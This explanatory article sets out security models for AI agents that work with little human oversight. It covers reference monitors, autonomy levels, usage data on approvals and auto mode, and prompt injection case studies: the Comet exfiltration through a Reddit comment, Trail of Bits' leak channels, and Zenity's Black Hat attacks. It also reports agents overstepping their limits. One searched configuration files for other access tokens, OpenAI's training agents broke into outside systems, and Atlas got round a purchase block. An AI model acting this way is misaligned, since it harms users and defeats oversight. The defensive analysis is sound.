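# Security models for AI agents operating with reduced human oversight

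## What is a security model for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that chooses a series of actions towards a user's goal and carries them out with tools. It can send messages, edit files or pay bills, often without anyone checking the action first, whereas a chatbot without tools only produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. A security model for an agent is a statement of what its designers want to protect and from whom, which parts of the system they trust, and what enforces the limits. Computer scientists developed much of the vocabulary for such statements in the 1970s and 1980s, for shared computers. This vocabulary fits agents imperfectly because users describe an agent's task in ordinary language and the task can change during the work.

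The model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it instructions, context and tools and carries out the actions it requests. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic cycle. The model receives an input and produces a decision, which may be a tool call such as a database query or a piece of code to run. The tool's output goes back to the model as new information, and the cycle repeats. The harness also determines when the cycle stops, according to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

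One request can set off many rounds of this loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which returns control to the user only when the model produces a closing message. By then, the main output may be the code that the agent has written or changed on the user's machine. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes the same distinction between the final message and the outcome, using the example of a flight-booking agent. The transcript may end with an announcement that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, and a security model is concerned with that outcome.

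A browser agent reads web pages and clicks and types in a browser, often one in which the user is logged in. A crawler is a simpler program that fetches web pages automatically, for a search index, for model training or to answer a user's question. A badly behaved crawler mostly burdens the sites it visits, while a badly behaved browser agent can act in the user's name wherever the user has an open session.

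### An assistant that books a flight

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the dates of a Lisbon conference in their email and book a flight. The task is ordinary and takes one sentence to request, but it requires wide access. The assistant searches the mailbox, looks up fares on the web, and pays on an airline's site with a stored card.

| Part of the task | What the assistant can read | What it can change | Who else could influence it |
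|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Every stored message, including invoices and password resets | Nothing if access is read-only; otherwise sent and deleted mail | Anyone who knows the address |
| Web search | Public pages | Little directly, though each request can carry data out | Site owners, advertisers, people who post comments |
| Airline account | Past trips, passport details, companions' names | Bookings, cancellations, the user's profile | The airline and any outside company with content on the page |
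| Stored card | Perhaps only the last digits | The user's money | The seller, who sets the price and the terms |

The web search can also leak private data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS in which the app displayed an invisible image. The image's web address contained the user's conversation, so loading the image sent the conversation to the attacker's server. An assistant that can read private mail and request arbitrary web addresses can therefore send that mail out, even if nobody has given it permission to send anything.

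### The four parts of the model

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sorts security violations into the unauthorised release of information, its unauthorised modification, and the unauthorised denial of its use. For the travelling user, these might be a leaked passport number, a cancelled booking and a locked airline account. The paper uses "unauthorised" to mean contrary to the desire of the person who controls the information, so the definition covers not only attackers but also a helpful assistant that does something its user did not want.

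Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force that designers of commercial systems had assumed a benign environment, so their controls served to contain accidents. The Air Force had managed with such systems by keeping outsiders away and giving every user the highest clearance that the stored information required. It now wanted people with different clearances to share one machine, and Anderson's panel concluded that the defence had to assume a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run their own programs. An agent is in a similar position because it is already inside the system with real permissions. An attacker can influence it by controlling some of the pages, documents or tool outputs it reads, and needs no access to the model's internals.

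The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for a system to be secure. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes in it the operating system, the mechanisms that isolate programs from one another, the written policy, and the component that applies the policy, but not the model. The paper makes no assumption about how the model behaves or how well it resists manipulation, much as an operating system is designed without assumptions about the programs it runs. In the flight example, the trusted computing base would include the payment service's spending limit but not the model, the inbox or the airline's page.

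Su and colleagues instead want safety to come from the agent's own ability to anticipate failures and regulate its behaviour, and they propose an architecture for this. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since they object to relying *solely* on access controls and filters, while the systems researchers object to relying solely on the model. The difference still matters, because a rule that blocks any charge above €400 holds whatever happens to the model, as long as the payment service works, and the model's judgement offers no such assurance. But nobody knows how to write "book what I would have chosen" as a rule, so the user has to rely on the model's judgement for that part of the job.

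Anderson called the enforcement mechanism a reference monitor. It is a component outside the model that checks every requested action against a policy and cannot be bypassed. A payment gateway that compares each charge with the user's limit before releasing any money is a simple example. Anderson required the monitor to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. He found that a working system, the Honeywell 635, fell short of these requirements. It checked that each user's program stayed within its own area of memory, but suspended that check while most of the operating system ran on the program's behalf. Treating the operating system as the monitor did not help, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. The size requirement would also be hard to meet if a second language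 model were used as the monitor.

### Older principles, and the confused deputy

Least privilege is the principle that a component gets only the permissions its task needs. In Saltzer and Schroeder's airline example, a reservations clerk might be allowed to make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, while only a boarding agent may print the passenger list for a flight. For the assistant, least privilege would mean access to messages about the Lisbon trip and not to ten years of mail. Saltzer and Schroeder justified the principle mainly as a way to limit damage from accidents and errors, so it is useful even when nobody is attacking.

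Complete mediation requires checking every access to every object. The payment gateway must check the retry after a declined payment as well as the original charge. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since then. A user's permission for one purchase on Monday does not cover another on Tuesday. They presented their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

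Both principles are harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software. The developer of a phone app knows what it is for and can request a fixed set of permissions at installation. When a user asks an agent to "sort out my trip", nobody knows which tools it will need until it is partway through the task, so a person or program has to predict the permissions from the request and revise them as the agent works. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as an open research problem.

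Information flow control labels data by source and sensitivity and uses the labels to block prohibited flows, such as passport details going to a fare-comparison site. Browsers separate websites by origin, which is the combination of protocol, host and port. In delegation, a person or organisation grants an agent limited authority that other systems can verify.

A system can check permissions correctly and still go wrong. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) shows this with a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its engineers had given a compiler permission to write in its own directory so it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user who had learned that file's name gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating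 system let it overwrite the billing records.

The user could not have written to that file directly. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with two sets of permissions, the user's and its own, and could not specify which it was using for a given file. The code that wrote the output had been correct until the engineers added the extra permission. Hardy proposed giving the program an unforgeable token that both identifies a particular file and authorises its use, so that knowing the file's name is not enough to open it.

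The travel assistant is a deputy of this kind. It holds the user's authority over the mailbox, the airline account and the card, and it reads text from strangers. If an email from a supposed hotel asks for a copy of the traveller's passport and the assistant sends one, the mail system treats this as a permitted user attaching a permitted file, even though the request came from a stranger.

### What the person at the keyboard was doing

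When people booked their own flights, their attention provided some security, even though the software's security model did not usually count it as a control. A person reading the hotel's message might notice that the sender's address was odd, or that the conference had moved from Lisbon to Lagos. A person takes ten minutes to make one booking, so cannot make forty in a minute. Most people stop once they have bought the ticket and do not go on to tidy the airline account. If something goes wrong, the bank and the airline know whom to ask.

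Computer security has occasionally acknowledged this kind of help. Saltzer and Schroeder allowed that contracts, ignorance or barbed wire might provide some of the protection a system needs. Their paper's glossary defines a user as the individual accountable for an identifiable set of activities, and a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which gives people a chance to judge whether the access is needed. They also gave an example of protection that depends on an attacker being slow. The 456,976 possible four-letter passwords may be enough if an attacker has to type each one at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second gets through them in under half a second. People's tendency to notice oddities and not go beyond their task is harder to document, and the case for it here rests more on common experience than on measurement.

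*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists the human as a weak link: a user may allow a malicious program because they didn't understand a permission prompt, an administrator may write too generous a policy, and a developer may leave a bug in the reference monitor. Designers can restore some human judgement with an approval prompt, which lets a person allow or refuse one proposed action before the harness carries it out. But people pay less attention after many routine prompts, a problem called approval fatigue. A permission classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks the proposed action in the person's place, avoids this fatigue but can't be held accountable for its decisions.

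### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account of a permission classifier for the company's coding agent, distinguishes four reasons an agent might do something dangerous.

An agent takes an overeager action when it tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. For example, if an airline declines the user's stored card, an assistant might search old emails, find a company card number and pay with that. In a similar case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Such actions are hard to catch because the agent's reasoning contains nothing hostile and looks like ordinary problem-solving.

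Honest mistakes come from misjudging what an action will affect. The assistant cancels an older booking that clashes with the new one because it thinks the booking is only for the user, but it also covers two colleagues. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job" on a computing cluster. The agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although that job could have belonged to someone else.

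In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content an agent will read, so that the agent acts on the attacker's behalf. For example, a fare-comparison page might contain an instruction, invisible to human visitors, for any assistant to forward the traveller's itinerary to a given address.

Anthropic's fourth cause is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. For example, training might have left the assistant trying to complete bookings regardless of what the user wanted. It might then buy a seat the user had only asked it to hold, and delete the confirmation email. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see misalignment in practice, though it tests every model it releases for this problem.

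That statement predates July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluation runs, with some model-level safeguards switched off, broke into systems at Hugging Face and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. No outside attacker was directing the agents, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes, so serious harm without an attacker is no longer hypothetical. OpenAI had blocked direct connections to the internet, but the agents could reach a shared service for downloading software packages, which made outside requests on their behalf. This was a failure of complete mediation, and the service was in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. It is less clear whether the incident counts as misalignment. The agents were pursuing their evaluation tasks, which makes it look like overeager behaviour on a very large scale, but no user had asked for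 anything like it.

The cause of an action may not matter for enforcement. Anthropic's defence in all four cases is to block the action, and the position paper also aims to prevent prohibited actions whatever their cause. But a monitor can only block what the policy prohibits. Suppose the assistant has read-only access to mail about the trip, can reach one airline's site and no other, and can spend at most €400. It can still buy a €380 non-refundable ticket for the wrong week, and the monitor would correctly allow the payment. An agent's blast radius is the harm it can still do after all enforced limits are applied. Here it is about the price of a ticket, plus whatever the assistant could disclose or alter on the airline's site.

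## How much do people still check what their agents do?

The flight-booking assistant could ask its user to confirm the dates, the fare and the payment, or it could book without asking and report afterwards. Engineers had scales for grading such choices long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' agents by risk, traces these scales back to Sheridan and Verplank, who described ten levels of automation for operating undersea equipment remotely. For agents, the framework adopts five levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they name each level after the user's remaining role.

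| Level | What the user does | How the Lisbon booking might go |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | The user searches for flights and asks the assistant to compare two fares |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The assistant finds a flight and the user takes over to choose the seat |
| 3. Consultant | Gives preferences and guidance while the agent leads | The assistant asks whether the user minds an early start |
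| 4. Approver | Responds only when the agent is stuck, needs credentials or wants to do something consequential | The assistant picks the flight and asks for a yes before paying |
| 5. Observer | Can read the log and switch the agent off, but cannot redirect it | The user learns of the booking from the log |

Feng and colleagues use one example agent to show that an assistant can operate at any of the five levels without changes to its model or tools. They put Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, at level 2. A crawler that collects pages overnight is at level 5, although it can do little except fetch them. For this reason, they treat autonomy separately from the capacity to act. An agent that runs unwatched all day but can use only a calculator is highly autonomous but can do little damage.

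The levels describe what people are supposed to do under a given design, but in practice they may do less. An approver who clicks yes to everything is close to an observer for security purposes. Finding out how much people actually check requires usage data, and most public data comes from companies that sell coding agents.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions. For Claude Code, the researchers could follow whole sessions. They timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question, or was interrupted by the user.

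The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and that barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It has fallen somewhat since mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled and the new users worked differently. The earlier rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests to Anthropic that it came partly from better models and partly from people giving the agent more autonomy.

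At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the proportion was above 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

These two trends are compatible because a user can stop a mistake either by refusing an approval prompt or by interrupting the agent. If Claude is about to edit the wrong file, a user who approves every action can refuse at the prompt, while a user who has turned the prompts off must stop the agent as it works. Anthropic interprets the pattern as a move from approving each step to monitoring and stepping in, and argues that experienced users have not necessarily given up oversight.

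That may be right, but the interruptions are weak evidence that users are paying attention to security. When Claude classified 500,000 of them, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Other users interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone. None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about a dangerous action, though some corrections may have prevented one. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder work.

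The comparison between new and experienced users is also limited to people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published in February had averaged about five a day. These frequent users may have differed from casual users from the start, and the figures cannot separate that difference from the effect of experience.

Agents sometimes stop on their own to consult the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and only 11% were to request approval or confirmation. These questions help a user who isn't watching closely, provided the model can detect its own uncertainty.

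A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed them to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Each prompt led to around ten actions, and sometimes more than a hundred. Prompts from people who knew the subject well led to twelve actions, compared with five for novices.

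This division matters for security because many harmful actions are execution decisions. For example, the agent in Anthropic's incident log that searched for other access tokens was still working on the task its user had chosen.

### Permission rules that allow almost anything

Claude Code users can write an allow-rule, which lets a named kind of command run without a prompt, as a middle option between approving every action manually and approving none. A narrow rule fits the principle of least privilege well. For example, a user might allow the command that runs a project's tests and continue to approve all other actions manually.

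The rules people write are mostly much broader. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for Bash, the program that runs typed commands on the user's machine. It reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. Permission to run any Python program is in practice permission to run anything, because a Python program can delete files, read passwords or start other programs. If both percentages are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one of these. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

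A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for Bash. The first figure counts sessions and the second counts users, so they can't be added together or compared directly with the February figures. They do show that by the summer of 2026, many users no longer worked with the product's default manual approvals.

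### Automatic checking becomes the default

Anthropic's answer was auto mode, its permission classifier. According to SQ Magazine, Anthropic released it as a research preview on 24 March 2026, when Team plan customers could choose to turn it on. The company expected the classifier at that stage to allow some risky actions and block some harmless ones (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) recalls asking two members of the Claude Code team how Anthropic ran Claude Code safely. They told him that almost everyone at the company used auto mode, which had become routine there by the summer.

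On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic had announced the change a week earlier, citing tests in which auto mode's classifier caught more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. Anthropic also stopped charging these users for the classifier's extra computation. Users who had already set a different default kept it. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through the API or a cloud provider still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change their default too. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week for new sessions on the same three plans, which extends the change beyond programming tools.

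The effect of the new default depends on what a user did before. For someone who read every prompt, an automatic check replaces a human one. Users who had allowed all Python commands gain a check, because auto mode suspends such broad rules. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Claude may also ask the user for permission after a single block. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves.

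The change also makes later usage data weaker evidence of trust. Before August, users had to choose to turn off the prompts, but a new user who now runs without them may only have accepted the default setting.

### OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI made a similar move in April 2026 but left the choice to users. In its default mode, Codex can work freely inside a sandbox, a confined area of the computer, and must ask the user before doing anything outside it. Full Access mode removes the confinement. The new Auto-review mode keeps the sandbox but has a separate agent review requests to leave it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that sessions in this mode stop for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval.

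One illustration follows 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox limited what could go wrong, so the 9,280 actions that stayed inside it needed no approval, even under manual approval, the older and stricter setting. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the remaining 720. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found another way forward in four of the refused cases, so only three reached the user.

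The same habits appear at OpenAI as at Anthropic. Trębacz and colleagues found a "sizable minority" of internal users who allowed every command beginning with "python", though they give no percentage. Auto-review accounted for most of the text that OpenAI's staff processed through the Codex desktop app.

OpenAI's usage figures suggest why step-by-step approval becomes impractical. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) counted how many agents each person ran at the same time during one week in June. Among OpenAI staff, 28.6% had at some point run five or more at once, while about two-thirds of users outside the company never ran more than one at a time. OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile accumulated about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock. Nobody can watch all of that work, because some of it must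 happen while the person is asleep. Tasks are also longer. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, 25.6% of sampled individual users had by May 2026 made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours.

The Next Web points out that every statistic in the Codex paper comes from a company with a financial interest in the product. The same is true of Anthropic's figures.

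### How far do the coding figures apply elsewhere?

Two competing companies found users replacing individual approvals with broad permissions, so users of coding agents in general are probably making the same shift. The percentages are less likely to apply to other kinds of work, because programmers can run code to see whether it works, compare it with the previous version, and review it before release. Anthropic warns that the shift from approval to monitoring may be slower, or take another form, in fields where checking the output requires as much expertise as producing it. Browser agents pose a different problem because when they send an email or pay a fare, there is no draft stage when someone could catch a mistake.

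Data from interactive coding sessions also leaves out the agents that people watch least. Anthropic excluded non-interactive use, such as scheduled jobs, from its study of decisions, but acknowledged that such use is a substantial part of Claude Code's activity.

Anthropic's data from its public API cover a wider range of agents, since other companies use the API to build their own. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, Claude classified 73% as having a human involved in some way and 0.8% as irreversible. The 73% figure is an upper bound, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when they had none. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Nearly half the calls were still for software engineering.

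The low share of irreversible calls is less reassuring than it looks, because a single irreversible call can make the outcome of a whole task irreversible. If booking a flight takes a hundred calls and only the payment is hard to undo, then only 1% of the calls are irreversible, but every completed booking includes one.

### Crawlers and agents in web traffic

Most crawlers run without anyone approving each request, so their growth adds to the activity that no person checks. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for more than 20% of the web, reported in June 2026 that bots had overtaken people. Shrivastava, in *AI bots are reshaping the internet as human traffic loses dominance*, puts bots at 57.5% of global web requests and people at 42.5%. These figures count only requests for HTML, the basic text of web pages, and leave out the images and other files that a human visitor's browser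 also loads (VPNCentral, *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data*). By a broader Cloudflare measure, bots made up around 30% of traffic in 2025 (FlowingData, *Bots account for almost a third of web traffic*, 2025). Cloudflare's chief executive has called the data a little "messy" (InfoCom, *Η Cloudflare βλέπει τα bots να περνούν μπροστά από τους ανθρώπους online*, 2026).

Estimates of bot and AI traffic vary by network. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, which covers more than 5,000 websites that use the company's tracking tools, attributes 35% of visits to bots and 28% of bot traffic to AI. AI therefore accounts for about a tenth of all visits.

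Most of these bots aren't agents either. Bots that had nothing to do with AI already made more HTML requests than people did at the start of 2025, although Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, present Cloudflare's majority figure as a milestone for "agent traffic". Their breakdown of crawler requests by purpose shows that 52% collected material for AI training in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. A smaller group of crawlers fetches pages to answer a user's question, and the user reads the answer but usually not the pages behind it. Cloudflare recorded a more than fifteenfold increase in this kind of crawling during 2025.

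Agents that click links and fill in forms are growing fastest. Fortune (2026) cites the security firm HUMAN Security for a rise of 7,851% in a year, or roughly eightyfold. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) notes that, in the same research, they were still a tiny percentage of the total.

Request counts are also a poor guide to how many decisions people have handed over. InfoCom contrasts a shopper who visits five sites before buying something with an AI service that might examine 5,000. That service would make as many visits as a thousand shoppers but only one purchase. What an agent can reach matters more than how many pages it loads. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that DataDome, a bot-protection company, recorded a 41.5% rise in AI agent traffic in the third quarter of 2026 and found Meta's Muse reaching sensitive online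 forms.

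## How can a web page take over an agent that reads it?

An agent has to read text that other people wrote on web pages to do its job. Indirect prompt injection exploits this, and it works because of how a language model receives its input.

The harness converts the model's input into tokens, which are short pieces of text in numerical form. It joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the page into a single sequence, and the model computes its next output from the whole sequence. The harness can insert markers to show where the user's request ends and the page begins. But the markers are tokens too, and nothing outside the model forces it to treat the text after them as information rather than instructions. Developers train models to give priority to the user's words, which makes this behavior very likely but doesn't guarantee it. When the travel assistant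 reads an email from a supposed hotel, the email's text is in the same sequence as the user's request for a flight to Lisbon.

### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

Web developers have solved a problem that looks very similar, called SQL injection. Many websites keep their data in databases that accept commands in a language called SQL. Careless programmers used to paste whatever a visitor typed into these commands, so a visitor could type a fragment of SQL into a form and change what the database did. The standard remedy is to send the command and the visitor's text separately. The database works out the command's structure before it processes the text, so nothing the visitor types can become part of the command.

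In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a script into a page on someone else's website, and visitors' browsers run it with that site's authority. Sites prevent this by converting special characters so that the browser displays the text instead of running it. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in January 2026, treats prompt injection as functionally the same attack because both blur the boundary between data and instructions.

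The remedies for SQL injection don't work for prompt injection. SQL has a formal grammar, so a program can tell exactly where a command ends, but English has no punctuation that turns an instruction into harmless text. One defence, StruQ, trains a model to separate instructions from data in its input. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked StruQ with text placed only in the data part and succeeded in every case they tested. Most of their attempts imitated instructions from the system's developer.

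Another difference is that an agent often should act on what it reads, while a database never needs to act on a visitor's surname. If the conference website announces that the event has moved from May to June, the assistant ought to look for flights in June. A rule that stopped page text from influencing the agent's actions would also prevent this change. Attackers can therefore present a harmful action as a routine step in the user's own task. In one successful attack that Nasr and colleagues describe, text with nothing obviously hostile in it made deleting a file look like ordinary record-keeping for a calendar change.

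### From a public comment to a private mailbox

In August 2025, the browser company Brave, which was developing its own agent to compete with Comet's, disclosed an attack on Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI search company Perplexity. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a demonstration in which a user opened a Reddit post and clicked a button to summarise the page. One comment on the post contained instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag.

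Comet's first failure was sending part of the page to its model without distinguishing the user's request from the website's content, which gave an anonymous commenter a chance to direct the agent. Its second was giving the agent far more power than the task required. Summarising a discussion doesn't involve opening other websites, but the agent could visit any site and act there with the user's existing logins.

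The agent opened the user's Perplexity account page and read their email address. It then started a new login at a variant spelling of Perplexity's web address, which the browser treated as a separate site where the user had not yet logged in. Perplexity emailed a one-time password. Such passwords are based on the assumption that anyone who can read the mailbox is its owner or has the owner's permission.

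The user was already logged in to Gmail, so the agent opened the mailbox and read the password. It then posted the email address and the password in a reply to the original Reddit comment, where the attacker could collect them and take over the account. The user did nothing after clicking the summary button. Reddit, Gmail and Perplexity's login system each handled requests that appeared to come from a legitimate user, as the operating system did in Hardy's story.

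Perplexity acknowledged the report on 27 July 2025, two days after receiving it, and made an initial fix. Brave found the fix incomplete the next day. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed, and Brave published its account a week later. But further testing showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack.

In October, Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) disclosed that Comet could also be attacked through images of a page, and reported a related flaw in the Fellou browser. A filter that removes hidden text from a page's code would miss instructions that the model reads from an image.

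### Why the barriers between websites stop working

Browsers normally prevent a script on one website from reading data on another. This rule, the same-origin policy, is why a recipe site can't read a visitor's bank balance, even if the visitor has the bank open in another tab. The policy doesn't restrict the person using the browser, who can copy a code from an email into a login form. An agent has the same freedom, so it can read a page on one site and act on another without either site's code having to access the other site.

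Browsers also run pages from different sites in separate processes, so that a malicious page can't read another site's data from memory. Lee, Keum and colleagues point out in *Site Isolation is Dead* that agents often have to work across these boundaries to complete a user's task.

Trail of Bits divides an agentic browser into four zones. They are the conversation with the agent, the outside servers that run the model, the websites the user visits, and the rest of the internet. Data can cross between them in four dangerous ways:

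| Movement of data | What an attacker can do with it |
|---|---|
| From an untrusted source into the conversation | Influence what the agent reports or does |
| From the user's websites into the conversation | Bring private data within the agent's reach |
| From the conversation into the user's websites | Log the user in to a different account, or add entries to their browsing history |
| From the conversation to the outside internet | Carry data to a place where the attacker can see it |

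The first movement is enough to mislead someone. Trail of Bits used a document to make an agent claim that Yuri Gagarin had been the first man on the Moon. If the agent can also send data out, the attacker can obtain the conversation. If it can also reach private websites, the attacker can obtain data from any service where the user has logged in. The browsers the researchers tested automatically reused the user's cookies, the small files that let a website recognise someone who has already logged in. The firm compares this with cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which one page makes the browser send a request to another site in the user's name.

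In another of its demonstrations, a page caused the agent to log the user in to an account that the attacker controlled. The user might then enter private information there, believing the account was their own.

Restricting which addresses an agent may contact didn't reliably stop data from leaking. The researchers encoded data in the names of non-existent subdomains of a permitted site, which revealed the data when the browser tried to look them up. They also put data into unusual Google searches, which a website owner can monitor through Google's statistics. The attacker doesn't need a website, either. In one test, a direct message on Instagram led the agent to disclose contact names and parts of other messages.

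Trail of Bits recommends extending the same-origin policy to the agent. After reading content from one origin, an agent could send requests only to that origin, and after reading content from several, it could send no requests at all. This rule would have stopped the Comet attack before the agent reached Gmail. It would also stop the Lisbon booking, because an assistant that had found the conference dates in the user's mail could no longer contact the airline. The firm considers the proposal flexible but says it needs further research.

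Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined seven agentic browsers and found that they draw these boundaries in many different places. A single web page can combine several origins, as when a private page contains another company's advertisement. The browser prevents the advertisement from reading the page around it, but an agent may read both together. In such cases, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection, according to a University of Washington summary of the study.

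### Five products at Black Hat

On 5 August 2026, the security company Zenity presented attacks on five products at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. It described them as "zero-click", meaning that the victim didn't have to click a malicious link or approve the attack. The victim still had to use the agent, for instance by asking for a summary of recent emails. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* and SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* report the consequences and some of the companies' responses:

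| Product | What the agent did | Response or existing protection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Leaked the user's Gmail, shared their Google Drive and helped the attacker take over several accounts | Anthropic classified the reports as "informative"; unpatched when Zenity published |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Sent phishing messages from the user's WhatsApp account; arranged an Amazon order to the attacker's address | OpenAI acknowledged the report; unpatched when Zenity published |
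| Perplexity Comet | Read local files and gave the attacker the user's 1Password vault | Perplexity blocked access to local files, after which Zenity bypassed the fix |
| Gemini in Chrome | Deleted live servers in the user's Amazon cloud account | A block on access to local programs, which Zenity bypassed |
| Copilot in Edge | Corrupted an entire database | A block on access to local programs, which Zenity bypassed |

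In the Amazon order, OpenAI had prevented Atlas from pressing the final purchase button, but Atlas got the order placed by asking Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to do it. The safeguard fell short of complete mediation because it blocked one way of making a purchase and left another open.

Several attacks went beyond websites. Programs on a computer often trust requests from that same computer, because outsiders normally can't send them. Comet could make such requests, and Zenity used two locally installed AI tools to gain remote control of the machine. The researchers also planted false entries in the browsing history, which the agent later accepted as facts about the user. The entries remained until someone deleted them by hand.

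The best-documented fix is for Comet. According to Particle.news' *Zenity Labs Details PleaseFix Flaws in Agentic Browsers*, Zenity reported the calendar attack in October 2025 and Perplexity released a first fix on 23 January 2026. Zenity bypassed it by writing a local file's address differently, and Perplexity blocked that bypass on 13 February. Notebookcheck reports two bypasses, while Particle.news describes one. For the research as a whole, CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that some companies issued fixes and others considered the behaviour intended, but it doesn't say how Google or Microsoft responded.

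The disagreement over what counts as a flaw is partly about design. *PleaseFix* (Bargury, 2026) describes the weaknesses as design choices, such as Comet opening up the user's files and Claude being able to run scripts on any website. Bargury co-founded Zenity, which sells protection for agents and announced $125 million in new funding that same week. Zenity's demonstrations are still evidence that the attacks worked, but the company has a commercial reason to argue that browser companies can't solve the problem themselves.

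OpenAI launched Atlas on 21 October 2025 and has since deprecated it, according to a notice on the launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). Notebookcheck gave the shutdown date as 9 August 2026, four days after Zenity's talk. Zenity had reported its findings to OpenAI in January, so the timing alone doesn't show that the research led to the closure.

### Deception without hidden instructions

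A model that ignored every instruction on a web page could still be misled by a false statement on it. *WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* argues that earlier research focused on prompt injection and overlooked the tricks that criminals already use on people. A fake warning or a misleading button might also fool an agent, which may be able to act on the deception across many accounts before anyone notices.

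The paper sets out 20 attacks, drawn from traditional web threats and threats specific to language models, and its researchers implemented 18. Ten older web threats reappeared, often with greater effect, once untrusted content could influence an agent. The researchers then tried 14 of the attacks on four major models from several companies and reproduced them on all four, so a defect in one company's training is an unlikely explanation. The paper describes the agent as a confused deputy because it can't distinguish the steps of its task from an attack that imitates them.

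The software around the model also affects whether an attack succeeds. *WebTrap Park* (2026), a testing platform with 1,226 tasks, found clear differences in security between agent frameworks, the software used to build agents. Two companies using the same model could therefore expose their users to different risks.

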